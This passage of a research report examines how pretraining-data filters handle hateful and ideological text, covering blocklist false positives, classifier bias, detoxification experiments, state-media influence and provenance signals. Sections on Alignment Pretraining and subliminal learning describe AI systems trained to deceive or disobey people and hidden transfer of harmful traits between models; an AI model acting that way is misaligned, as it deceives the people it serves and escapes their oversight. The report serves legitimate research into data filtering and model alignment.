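Some of these removals served the list's purpose, since "lesbian" is a common search term for pornography. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be more than ten points higher or lower. These figures suggest that most of the removed pages mentioning either word were offensive or sexual, but that the list also removed a good part of the web's non-pornographic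 writing about gay people's lives, the material a developer would most want to keep.

Classifiers make a similar mistake when a group's name occurs often in abuse, as older systems' poor scores on HateCheck's neutral sentences show. Ghimire compares two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman. When the man is Christian, toxic-bert's toxicity score is 0.68, and when he is Muslim it is 0.90. A filter that deletes text scoring above 0.7 would keep the first news report and delete the second. Language models can also be sensitive to group names. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused requests more often when users said they were Black than when users wrote in African American English.

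### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them, using it among themselves to show solidarity or simply as a form of address. C4's blocklist includes reclaimed slurs for Black people and gay men. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find a reclaimed slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A blocklist can't take the speaker into account, so it removes both affectionate and hostile uses.

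Insults without slurs cause the same problem. Friends are often rude to one another to be friendly, and drag queens trade elaborate mock insults to entertain. Unlike the courteous racist essay, a transcript of such an exchange has hostile wording but no hostile meaning, so it looks like abuse to a reader who doesn't know the audience.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang checked by members of the community, offers some evidence on how filters handle this. The researchers scored its examples with the toxicity classifier from the Dolma pipeline and a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen's data. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some other slang scored equally high. One likely cause is that the classifiers treated a vulgar word for women as misogynistic, although queer speakers also use it to mean "amazing". The Dolma classifier rated gay men's slang the most toxic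 of any subgroup's, while HateBERT rated bisexual women's slang the most toxic. The choice of classifier therefore partly determines which community loses text.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an attempt to improve tweet classification by inferring who is speaking. The team trained one model to guess from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author was LGBTQ+, then combined its output with that of a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the combination did about as well as a strong classifier that made no such guess. The guesses may have been too inaccurate to help, or the tweets' wording may already have provided most of the information. Developers filtering web pages usually have no author profiles, and inferring strangers' sexual orientation to clean a corpus would raise the same ethical objection that Dodge and colleagues raised against guessing authors'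 identities.

Even a correct guess wouldn't settle whether a word is acceptable. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of extremist vocabulary, reports that attitudes to reclaimed words vary within the communities concerned and that automated moderation doesn't capture this variation. Some gay people object to a slur that others use for themselves, so a single rule for the word will be wrong for part of the group.

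### Which people a filter removes

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl and used software to find people's names in them. They matched these names to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin, which they had built from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. They then applied seven filters and calculated the share of mentions each one removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

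| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Refined Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
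| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The two lists and three classifiers removed women more often than men of the same origin in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Perspective removed post-colonial women and men equally often. The quality filters removed men more often in every case.

Some of the removed mentions of women involve pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, although it isn't among the most common occupations of Western women in the full samples. Other removals are harder to defend. The phrases that most often triggered the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Filtering on "married to" would delete sentences from many biographies.

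The quality filters changed the balance between the sexes more than the harm filters did. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the table, their share would fall to about 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and rise to about 24.7% after the filter modelled on OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Apart from the Shutterstock list, the harm filters removed less than 1% of mentions, so even lopsided errors have a small effect on the corpus.

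These figures are limited because the database has far more men and Westerners than women and people from elsewhere. It also covers only people notable enough for an entry, so the test provides no evidence about a page on "Muslim women" in general. And because the test counts mentions, it doesn't identify who wrote the pages.

The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that a quality filter will also remove harmful text. Both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that a list or classifier had flagged as harmful than of all sentences. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the other kept 69.3% and 55%. Many of the flagged sentences may have been harmless, given how the flagging works, but a developer who relies on quality filtering to make toxicity filtering unnecessary, as the Apertus developers did for two English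 datasets, should test that assumption.

The harm filters didn't agree with each other either. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

### The word "shaheed"

The best-documented dispute over a single word concerns the use of "shaheed" on social media. Arabic speakers use the word, usually translated as "martyr", for people who die for their country or a cause, and for victims of accidents, violence and natural disasters. It is also a first name and a surname in some Muslim communities, and several other languages have borrowed it. Extremists use it to glorify people who died while committing terrorist attacks.

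Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to treat the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. It made no exception for journalists or for people condemning the person. Meta believed the word probably led to more removals under its content rules than any other word or phrase. In 2023 the company asked the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, whether to keep this policy.

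The Board published its answer in March 2024. It called the ban disproportionate and found that it fell mainly on speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word, many of them Muslims. It recommended that Meta remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains at least one of three signals of violence:

1. a picture of a weapon
2. a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
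3. a reference to an event that Meta has designated as, for example, a terrorist attack

Even then, posts that report on, neutrally discuss or condemn the person should stay up. The Board had paused its work after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and concluded that its recommendations also held under those conditions.

Meta had originally proposed six signals, including military language. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), its staff tested the Board's shorter list of three on real posts from countries where the word is common. The first results suggested that the three signals caught the most harmful posts without removing too many others, and in July 2024 the company committed to adopting them in full. CyberWell, an advocacy group, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the change could promote pro-terror content and urged Meta to put more resources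 into enforcing its remaining rules.

Meta's old rule was much narrower than a blocklist, because it applied only to posts about people on a list. A developer who put "shaheed" on a blocklist for training data would also delete pages about war memorials, news reports from Gaza and pages by anyone with that surname. The Board's approach would partly work for training data. A program can easily check whether a page contains both the word and the name of an attack. But a news report about the attack also contains both, so the developer would still need a classifier or a language-model judge to apply the exception for reporting.

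### The case for filtering

Speakers of the dialect might not object to losing much of the text that the C4 list removed. Deas and colleagues asked their native speakers whether each text with dialect features reinforced stereotypes and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to write. In the filtered C4, the speakers rated 24.5% of these texts as stereotyping and 28.9% as inappropriate. Both rates were higher in the unfiltered version, so the list did remove many texts of the kind it was meant to remove. A developer could reasonably prefer a model trained on less dialect text to one that learned the dialect from caricatures.

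The annotators barely agreed on these two questions, however. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping, compared with 0.75 for whether a text contained the dialect. The ratings therefore reflect three people's opinions more than any shared standard, and three other annotators might have kept much of what these three would delete. The researchers deliberately left the two terms undefined to learn the annotators' own views, which partly explains the disagreement.

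The list also failed to remove some inappropriate texts from C4. Many of these contained swear words that the list didn't match because the writer had respelled them or masked them with asterisks.

A defender of filtering can also point to a 2025 study, cited by Deas and colleagues, in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English. That preference concerns what a model writes, but a model also has to understand its users. The six open models audited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* were more likely to continue a text in standard English even when everything before it was in the dialect. The effect was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The audit doesn't show that filtering caused this, but a developer who removes most of a dialect from the training data can't expect the model to handle it well.

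## What a model learns from the text a filter keeps or removes

A filter's misses matter only if the model learns something harmful from the text that gets through. A model trains on billions of pages, so one racist essay may have no effect on it. A model can also learn an attitude from pages that contain nothing hostile, and a filter for hostile text would keep those pages.

### Knowledge and propensity

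*Knowledge* here means facts and instructions that a model can reproduce or apply, such as what "KLASP" stands for. A *propensity* is a tendency to behave a certain way or take a particular attitude when the prompt leaves the choice open, such as blaming immigrants when a user asks why crime has risen. Developers often want a model to have the knowledge without the propensity. For example, a model that helps moderators has to know what the "Great Replacement" theory claims but shouldn't present it as true.

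Filtering can remove knowledge effectively. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter, a plain blocklist of technical terms, removed about 8% of the documents. On questions where the models couldn't compare the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no loss.

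The researchers also trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models relearned it far less readily than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Other researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred training steps, whereas this test ran for 10,000. However, the filtered models could easily use a passage containing the answer to a question when the researchers put it in the prompt.

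A blocklist probably works here because it is hard to explain a laboratory technique without its technical terms, whereas people need no special vocabulary to argue that a religious minority can't be loyal.

Filtering out toxic text has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that a team led by Pratyush Maini had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, and examples in a prompt could still elicit harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in a small set of documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

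On this account, an ideology is mostly a propensity, along with some knowledge of codes, slogans, names of movements and invented statistics. A thorough filter might remove much of that knowledge. But a model needs very few facts to write that a group is inferior, and it can assemble the claim from history books, novels with prejudiced characters and news reports, all of which a developer would want to keep.

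### Experiments with toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the largest early test. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 (without its word list) and the Pile, another large collection. To filter out toxicity, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3. Models trained on the filtered text wrote less toxic text but did worse on question answering. They were also worse at recognising toxicity, even after every model had further training on labelled examples.

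Removing low-quality text had the opposite effect, improving the models' performance and making their writing more toxic. The documents with the highest Perspective toxicity scores were better written on average than those with the lowest, partly because books scored high on both quality and toxicity. This is another reason to doubt that a quality filter can replace a harm filter.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the study stopped at that stage. Developers now put chatbots through further training that discourages abuse, so the important measure is how toxic the model is afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore tested models before and after detoxification. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus enough posts from 4chan's politics board to make up between 0 and 25% of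 the mix. The base models became more toxic as the share rose to 20%, but those trained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify.

The researchers tried several ways of doing this: instructing the model to be respectful, training it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and steering it. Steering means finding the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing those numbers toward the harmless side while the model writes. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for what the models wrote after prompts from ToxiGen and from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse.

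| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If each direction is an arrow *v* of length 1, then:

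*entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j*

If the directions that represent toxicity and medical vocabulary in a model are 60 degrees apart, their cosine similarity is 0.5, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from medical vocabulary. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on plenty of toxic text may represent toxicity more separately, which would let developers suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

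The strong steering figures make the 4chan model look better than it is, because steering also made its ordinary writing worse. A better comparison uses settings that did similar damage, which the researchers measured as the model's error in predicting normal web text. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model (errors of 2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and the C4 model scored 19.8, but on Real Toxicity Prompts they scored 14.3 and 13.3. So the 4chan model had a large advantage on prompts about minority groups and none on the others.

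The benefit was also small with ordinary instruction training, which lowered the ToxiGen score to 39.3 for the C4 model and 37.6 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. When both models were strongly steered, the 4chan model gave harmful answers to 38.5% of 200 adversarial prompts and the C4 model to 46%. With 200 prompts, chance could explain that gap.

The experiment is better evidence about abuse than about ideology. Perspective supplied all the toxicity scores, so a model could have learned to write polite racism without raising its score. The "clean" text also contained ideology, since C4 includes pages from Stormfront. The study therefore compares a corpus full of open insults with one from which a word list has removed most of them.

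### Evidence that removal changes attitudes

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit from filtering. The study trained very small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. When the team instead deleted the same number of harmless sentences, performance fell just as much but bias fell less, so the drop in bias didn't come merely from having less text. Bias fell surprisingly little when a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences to be polite. The team suspects that the larger model's own style and biases entered the corpus. Another possible reason is that a polite paraphrase of a prejudiced sentence often keeps the prejudice.

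*Alignment Pretraining* examined a different attitude, namely how an AI system should act when it could gain something by deceiving or disobeying people. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The invented documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad course of action.

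| Training text | Bad choices, questions matching the invented documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped considerably, which shows it can affect how a model tends to behave, but adding good examples helped much more. After the usual later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time. The model with good examples did so 9% of the time, and it also did better than the filtered model. Surprisingly, the model with added examples of bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary model, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by up to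 four points.

Many of the good examples described an AI system that considered the harmful option and rejected it. The equivalent for hateful ideology would be text that states a prejudiced claim and rebuts it. Older toxicity classifiers are especially likely to delete such text, as Perspective's errors on HateCheck showed. If the analogy holds, those false positives remove harmless text that could also teach a model to reject the ideology.

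The analogy is uncertain because the tests were multiple-choice questions about how an AI assistant would act. A model's picture of its own role may be easier to change than its picture of a religious minority.

### Attitudes learned from text with no hostile content

Even a perfect filter for hateful text would keep innocuous-seeming text that may convey an ideology. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each on a narrow topic. One set answered economics questions from a free-market viewpoint in dry academic prose. Others took a left-leaning view of economics, expressed musical tastes associated with conservatives or progressives, or advised companies on personnel policy. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

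The models then shifted on topics that the training had never mentioned. For each question, the researchers had another model score the answer on a political scale and calculated:

*shift = average score after training − average score before*

Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's answers to the right on most topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning economics moved them to the left. Some answers were extreme. After training on right-leaning economics in a chatty style, the model produced text attributing most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. After training on left-leaning economics, it produced text arguing that political violence is useful.

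The extreme answers came mostly from leading questions, so they are weaker evidence of ideology than they seem. On a 0-to-1 scale of extremity, the original model's answers averaged 0.09 on questions that invited hard-right views and 0.11 on questions that invited hard-left views. After training on right-leaning economics, the averages were 0.28 and 0.31. The model had become more likely to go along with extreme questions from either side, so part of the change was a general loss of caution. The shifts on ordinary topics are better evidence because they followed the direction of the training text.

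Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt instead of training on them. Its answers moved in the same direction, but much less. This suggests that the model had already linked these opinions during pretraining, presumably because people who hold one often hold the others, and that further training strengthened the link. They also cite *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on harmless data such as outdated bird names can unexpectedly change a model's apparent identity.

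How far such shifts spread seems to follow a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behaviour within the topic of training (*p*) and outside it (*q*). The two rates roughly fit a line:

*probit(q) = a + b × probit(p)*

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If *a* is −1 and *b* is 1 (invented values), a behaviour that appears in 50% of answers on the trained topic appears in 16% of answers elsewhere, and one that appears in 84% appears in 50% elsewhere. Roughly the same line fitted models of different families and sizes. Training for less time reduced the spread mainly because the model learned the intended behaviour less well. For unsafe behaviour, changing only the model's later layers reduced the spread and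 kept the intended behaviour.

A model that voices an opinion doesn't necessarily treat it as true. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), training a model to play a character changed its manner of speaking but hardly changed which statements it internally represented as true. Training on narrowly harmful examples changed those representations across many subjects. Developers can presumably reverse a role more easily than a change in what the model represents as true, but the study didn't test which of these ideological web text produces.

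### Subliminal learning

In the cases above, a careful reader could at least see the slant of the training text. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through text that has no apparent connection with it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Teachers with harmful tendencies passed those on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

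Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether one model can pass a preference to another through ordinary sentences. They made GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, strongly favour an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A separate model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. They trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases from a model without a favourite animal.

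The student's preference rose by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles compared with that control. It rose by 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Training on these accurate paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A filter that reads the text can't detect this kind of influence, although tools that search for examples by their effect on a model might.

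But a favourite animal is much simpler than an ideology. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, in which the teacher gets its preference from an instruction, worked in only one of four models. It failed altogether when the trait was a claim relating two things, such as that AI is superior to humans. Most ideological beliefs are claims of that form. The paper also introduces a stronger method, which may overcome this failure.

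Subliminal learning has also been shown mainly between copies of the same model, and results across different models are mixed. Nobody has demonstrated that a human author's unstated prejudices pass to a model through unrelated writing. The risk for pretraining data comes from model-written text, especially when a developer uses an earlier version of a model to write or rephrase training text for the next. Filtering such text for hateful content may not be enough if the earlier version was biased.

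### State media in web text

Government propaganda offers a test on a more realistic scale, because it is plentiful, usually polite and fairly easy to trace. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China. The researchers looked for five-word sequences shared by CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, and articles that the Chinese state had written or coordinated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

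Researchers tested whether state-coordinated articles change a model by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on them. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

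The training experiment is the strongest evidence here that polite ideological text can change a model's attitude. Still, a model trained on 6,400 propaganda articles in a row at the end of training may learn more from them than one trained on the same articles scattered among billions of other pages. Waight and colleagues also found signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine people, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government than the English answer in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and other differences between the languages could contribute to it.

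*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. They presented matters in the state's terms in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English prompts. The gap was nearly the same whoever had developed the model, so a company's own censorship doesn't seem to explain it. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the bias.

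Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media sites in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. State media made up less than 1% of English pages throughout, but the share of those state media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The latest jump happened mostly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. These figures use the team's 2025 classification of outlets for every year, and a 2022 version gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

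The shares were far higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and government-controlled outlets produced most of these. In Chinese, the figure was 0.2%, an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li, Haider and colleagues counted only pages on state media's own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues matched sequences of words, which also finds copies on other sites.

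*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers remove Russian text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. The available Russian text on those topics is therefore one-sided as a whole, even if each page would be acceptable alone. A topic filter would presumably also delete the few dissenting pages, and the model would learn less about what Russians read.

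Most of this propaganda, like the RT story about biolabs, is only indirect evidence about hate, although the TildeOpen team mentions hostility toward gay people as one reason for its filter.

### Is it worth filtering ideology at all?

Someone who thinks filtering is futile can point to several of these results. Removing toxic text from the training data makes models worse at recognising it, and models that have seen some abuse can be easier to correct. A model can move toward an ideology after training on respectable economics, so removing hateful pages doesn't prevent every hateful answer. Later training has to shape the model's attitudes anyway.

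That conclusion goes too far, mainly because of how much toxic text the experiments used. Li and colleagues compared training data containing no 4chan text with data containing 5% or more, whereas GPT-4o classified about 0.3% of C4 pages as promoting hate or violence. Developers are choosing between perhaps 0.3% and 0.1%, a range the experiments didn't cover.

A large corpus can contain more hateful text than Li and colleagues' 10% 4chan mix, even if the percentage is much lower. If 0.3% of a three-trillion-token corpus is hateful, it contains 9 billion hateful tokens, over four times the amount of 4chan text in that mix. A filter that removed half would still leave 4.5 billion. If a model needs a certain amount of abuse to form a clear concept of it, a large model probably sees enough even after strict filtering. Li and colleagues' result may still apply to large models if the proportion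 matters more. Nobody knows which is right, and experiments on one-billion-parameter models trained on about 20 billion tokens can't settle the question.

The studies of further training have a similar weakness. Graham and colleagues trained on small sets with one consistent slant, but pretraining text is full of contradictions. Training on such sets can reveal which associations a model already has, and filtering might weaken those. If hateful essays taught the model to connect free-market economics with claims about race and IQ, a model trained without those essays might not connect them. Graham and colleagues didn't test this because they had no control over GPT-4.1's pretraining.

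Removing instructions and precise facts works, so a developer who fears a particular manual or list of targets has good reason to filter it out. Filtering can also shift attitudes, as the BabyLM and AI-behaviour experiments show, but good examples shifted them more in the one direct comparison. A developer with a limited budget should therefore keep text that answers prejudice, even if that lets some prejudice through, and should also keep the harmless dialect and writing about identity that broad filters remove.

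None of these experiments removed courteous ideological text from a large corpus while leaving rude text in place. To test the effect of such text, a developer could train one model on everything, one without the pages that a capable judge marks as promoting a hateful worldview, and one without an equal number of random pages on the same subjects. All three would then get the same later training and answer open-ended questions about the groups concerned. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so three of that size would take roughly 60,000 hours, not counting the judge. If the model without the hateful pages answered no differently from the one without the random pages, the text that blocklists miss would matter much less than their critics suppose, at least for models of that size.

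## Signals other than wording: source, community, time and effect on the model

People may use the same sentence in a coded sense or its ordinary one, and a judge that reads only the sentence can't tell which they intend. A developer may have evidence beyond the wording. One kind is *provenance*, which covers a text's site, author, community and date. Another comes from *data attribution* methods, which estimate how much a training example contributed to something the model does. A developer can't get all of this evidence for an ordinary web page.

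### Blocked sites and chosen sites

A site's name can turn a weak clue into a fairly strong one. Take the phrase that occurs in 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000, or 0.5%, use it as a dog whistle. Suppose a developer has a list of extremist sites, and that these sites hold a fifth of the coded documents but only a thousandth of the ordinary ones. A coded document is then 200 times likelier than an ordinary one to come from a listed site, and Bayes' rule gives:

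*odds on a listed site = (0.005 / 0.995) × (0.2 / 0.001) ≈ 1, which is a probability of about 50%*

Coded uses are more common on the listed sites, so a detector is far more useful there. If it catches 80% of coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, about 94% of its flags on those sites will be right, compared with 7% across the whole web.

The gain is limited to sites on the list. The other 4,000 coded documents are on unlisted sites, where the share of coded uses is still 0.4%. Sites can also copy extremist text from one another, as some do with Chinese state media articles.

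Blocking a site also removes everything else on it, such as the homeschooling conversations common on Stormfront. Instead of deleting the whole site, a developer can send its pages to a more expensive judge.

Developers can also collect reference text from sources they trust, train a classifier to tell it from random web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. GPT-3's developers did this with Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) investigated whose writing such filters remove. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the site's creator, and paired each description with another page from the same site. Software extracted the creators' interests, occupations and countries from the descriptions.

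They then applied ten filters to the paired pages, some for quality and some for detecting English. In one test they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and in another they removed the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, each occupation would keep about 10% of its pages in the first test and lose about 10% in the second.

| Reference text for the filter | Occupation with most pages in the top 10% | Occupation with most pages in the bottom 10% |
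|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |

Home inspectors presumably write no more hate than game developers do. The filters were measuring how much a page's subject resembled the reference text. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on average. Almost all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', contrary to a common suspicion.

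Location also mattered, with one language detector 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and in others the detector misclassified the names of people, places or products as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender, because few creators state them.

Choosing sites by quality also does little to keep out ideological content. The filters based on Reddit links and Wikipedia citations gave especially high scores to news and media pages. RT and Breitbart publish such pages, so these filters would probably keep their articles and discard a home inspector's.

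### Who writes and whom they talk to

Antisemites put triple brackets around the names of Jews, but Arviv, Hanouna and Tsur (2021), in *It's a Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, found that most people who used the brackets on Twitter meant something else. The brackets are therefore a less reliable blocklist entry than their strange appearance suggests. The researchers searched a 10% sample of public tweets from May and June 2016, when use of the symbol peaked, then downloaded the recent tweets of some 7,000 English-language users who had used it at least three times.

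They read the tweets of 1,000 of these users and classed 170 as spreading hatred and 55 as discussing the symbol. The other 775 used the brackets for other purposes, such as sending a virtual hug, "(((HUG)))", or showing that a radio station was broadcasting. A blocklist that included the symbol would have been wrong about 83% of these users. A rule that matched only brackets around a person's name would do better, but it would still flag people who adopted the symbol in protest. In Time's *The anti-Semitic symbol is called an (((echo)))*, the Anti-Defamation League reports that well-known Twitter users, Jewish and non-Jewish, put the brackets around their own names in solidarity.

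Arviv and colleagues tried to identify the hateful users from both their tweets and information about the people around them. A language model first scored every tweet. A second program then combined each user's scores with the scores of people the user had mentioned at least three times and of people who had mentioned the user at least three times. It also used measures of the user's position in the network, such as how many closed triangles of mentions the user belonged to. The team measured success with F1.

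| Information about each user | F1 |
|---|---|
| Own tweets | 0.61 |
| Own tweets, and tweets by people who mention the user | 0.63 |
| Own tweets, and position in the network | 0.77 |
| Own tweets, and tweets by people the user mentions | 0.78 |
| Own tweets, tweets by people the user mentions, and position | 0.80 |
| All of the above | 0.76 |

The people a user mentions were good evidence, but adding the people who mention the user made the best version worse. The researchers suggest that extremists mostly engage with one another, whereas mainstream users also engage with extremists, perhaps out of curiosity or to draw attention to them. With only 170 hateful users to divide between training and testing, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the jump from 0.61 to about 0.8 is less likely to be.

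Other research supports the idea that a person's community is informative about their posts. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (Schmitz, 2022) examined four Reddit forums devoted to racism, misogyny or mocking fat people. Members used more hate words elsewhere on Reddit after they became active in these forums. Some of them may have been growing more hateful anyway, but a filter can treat membership as evidence about a person's other posts whatever the cause.

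Evidence from networks might also reduce the harm to speakers of minority dialects, because it doesn't depend on how people write. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) classifies users by their networks with this aim. But network evidence also produces false positives. In the Twitter data, people who criticised the symbol often sat near the centre of the network because hateful users replied to them. A developer who removed text from everyone close to extremists would lose the arguments of many of their critics, and a model may learn more from those arguments than from most other text.

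A pretraining corpus rarely contains the data this method needs because, as Lucy and colleagues note, web crawls lack consistent information about users. A crawler saves single pages, so one person's posts are scattered across many documents, often without a name, and there is no list of contacts. LISTN-C, a program that finds in-group words from who uses them, needs the same data. A developer would have to collect forum archives separately and build profiles of millions of people who never agreed to it.

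Links between websites might be a substitute that doesn't involve profiling anyone. If the Twitter result carries over to websites, which nobody has shown, a page's outgoing links would be better evidence than its incoming links, because critics and journalists also link to extremists.

### Words that change their company

When a word takes on a coded sense, it begins to appear near different words. A program can look for this by splitting dated text into periods and computing a vector for the word in each period from the words around it. Words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, so if a word's vector turns sharply from one period to the next, people may have started using it in a new sense.

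A sudden change in how often a word is used can also be a signal. When 4chan users launched Operation Google, a moderator watching their board could have noticed the jump in uses of "google" within hours, without knowing what the word now meant.

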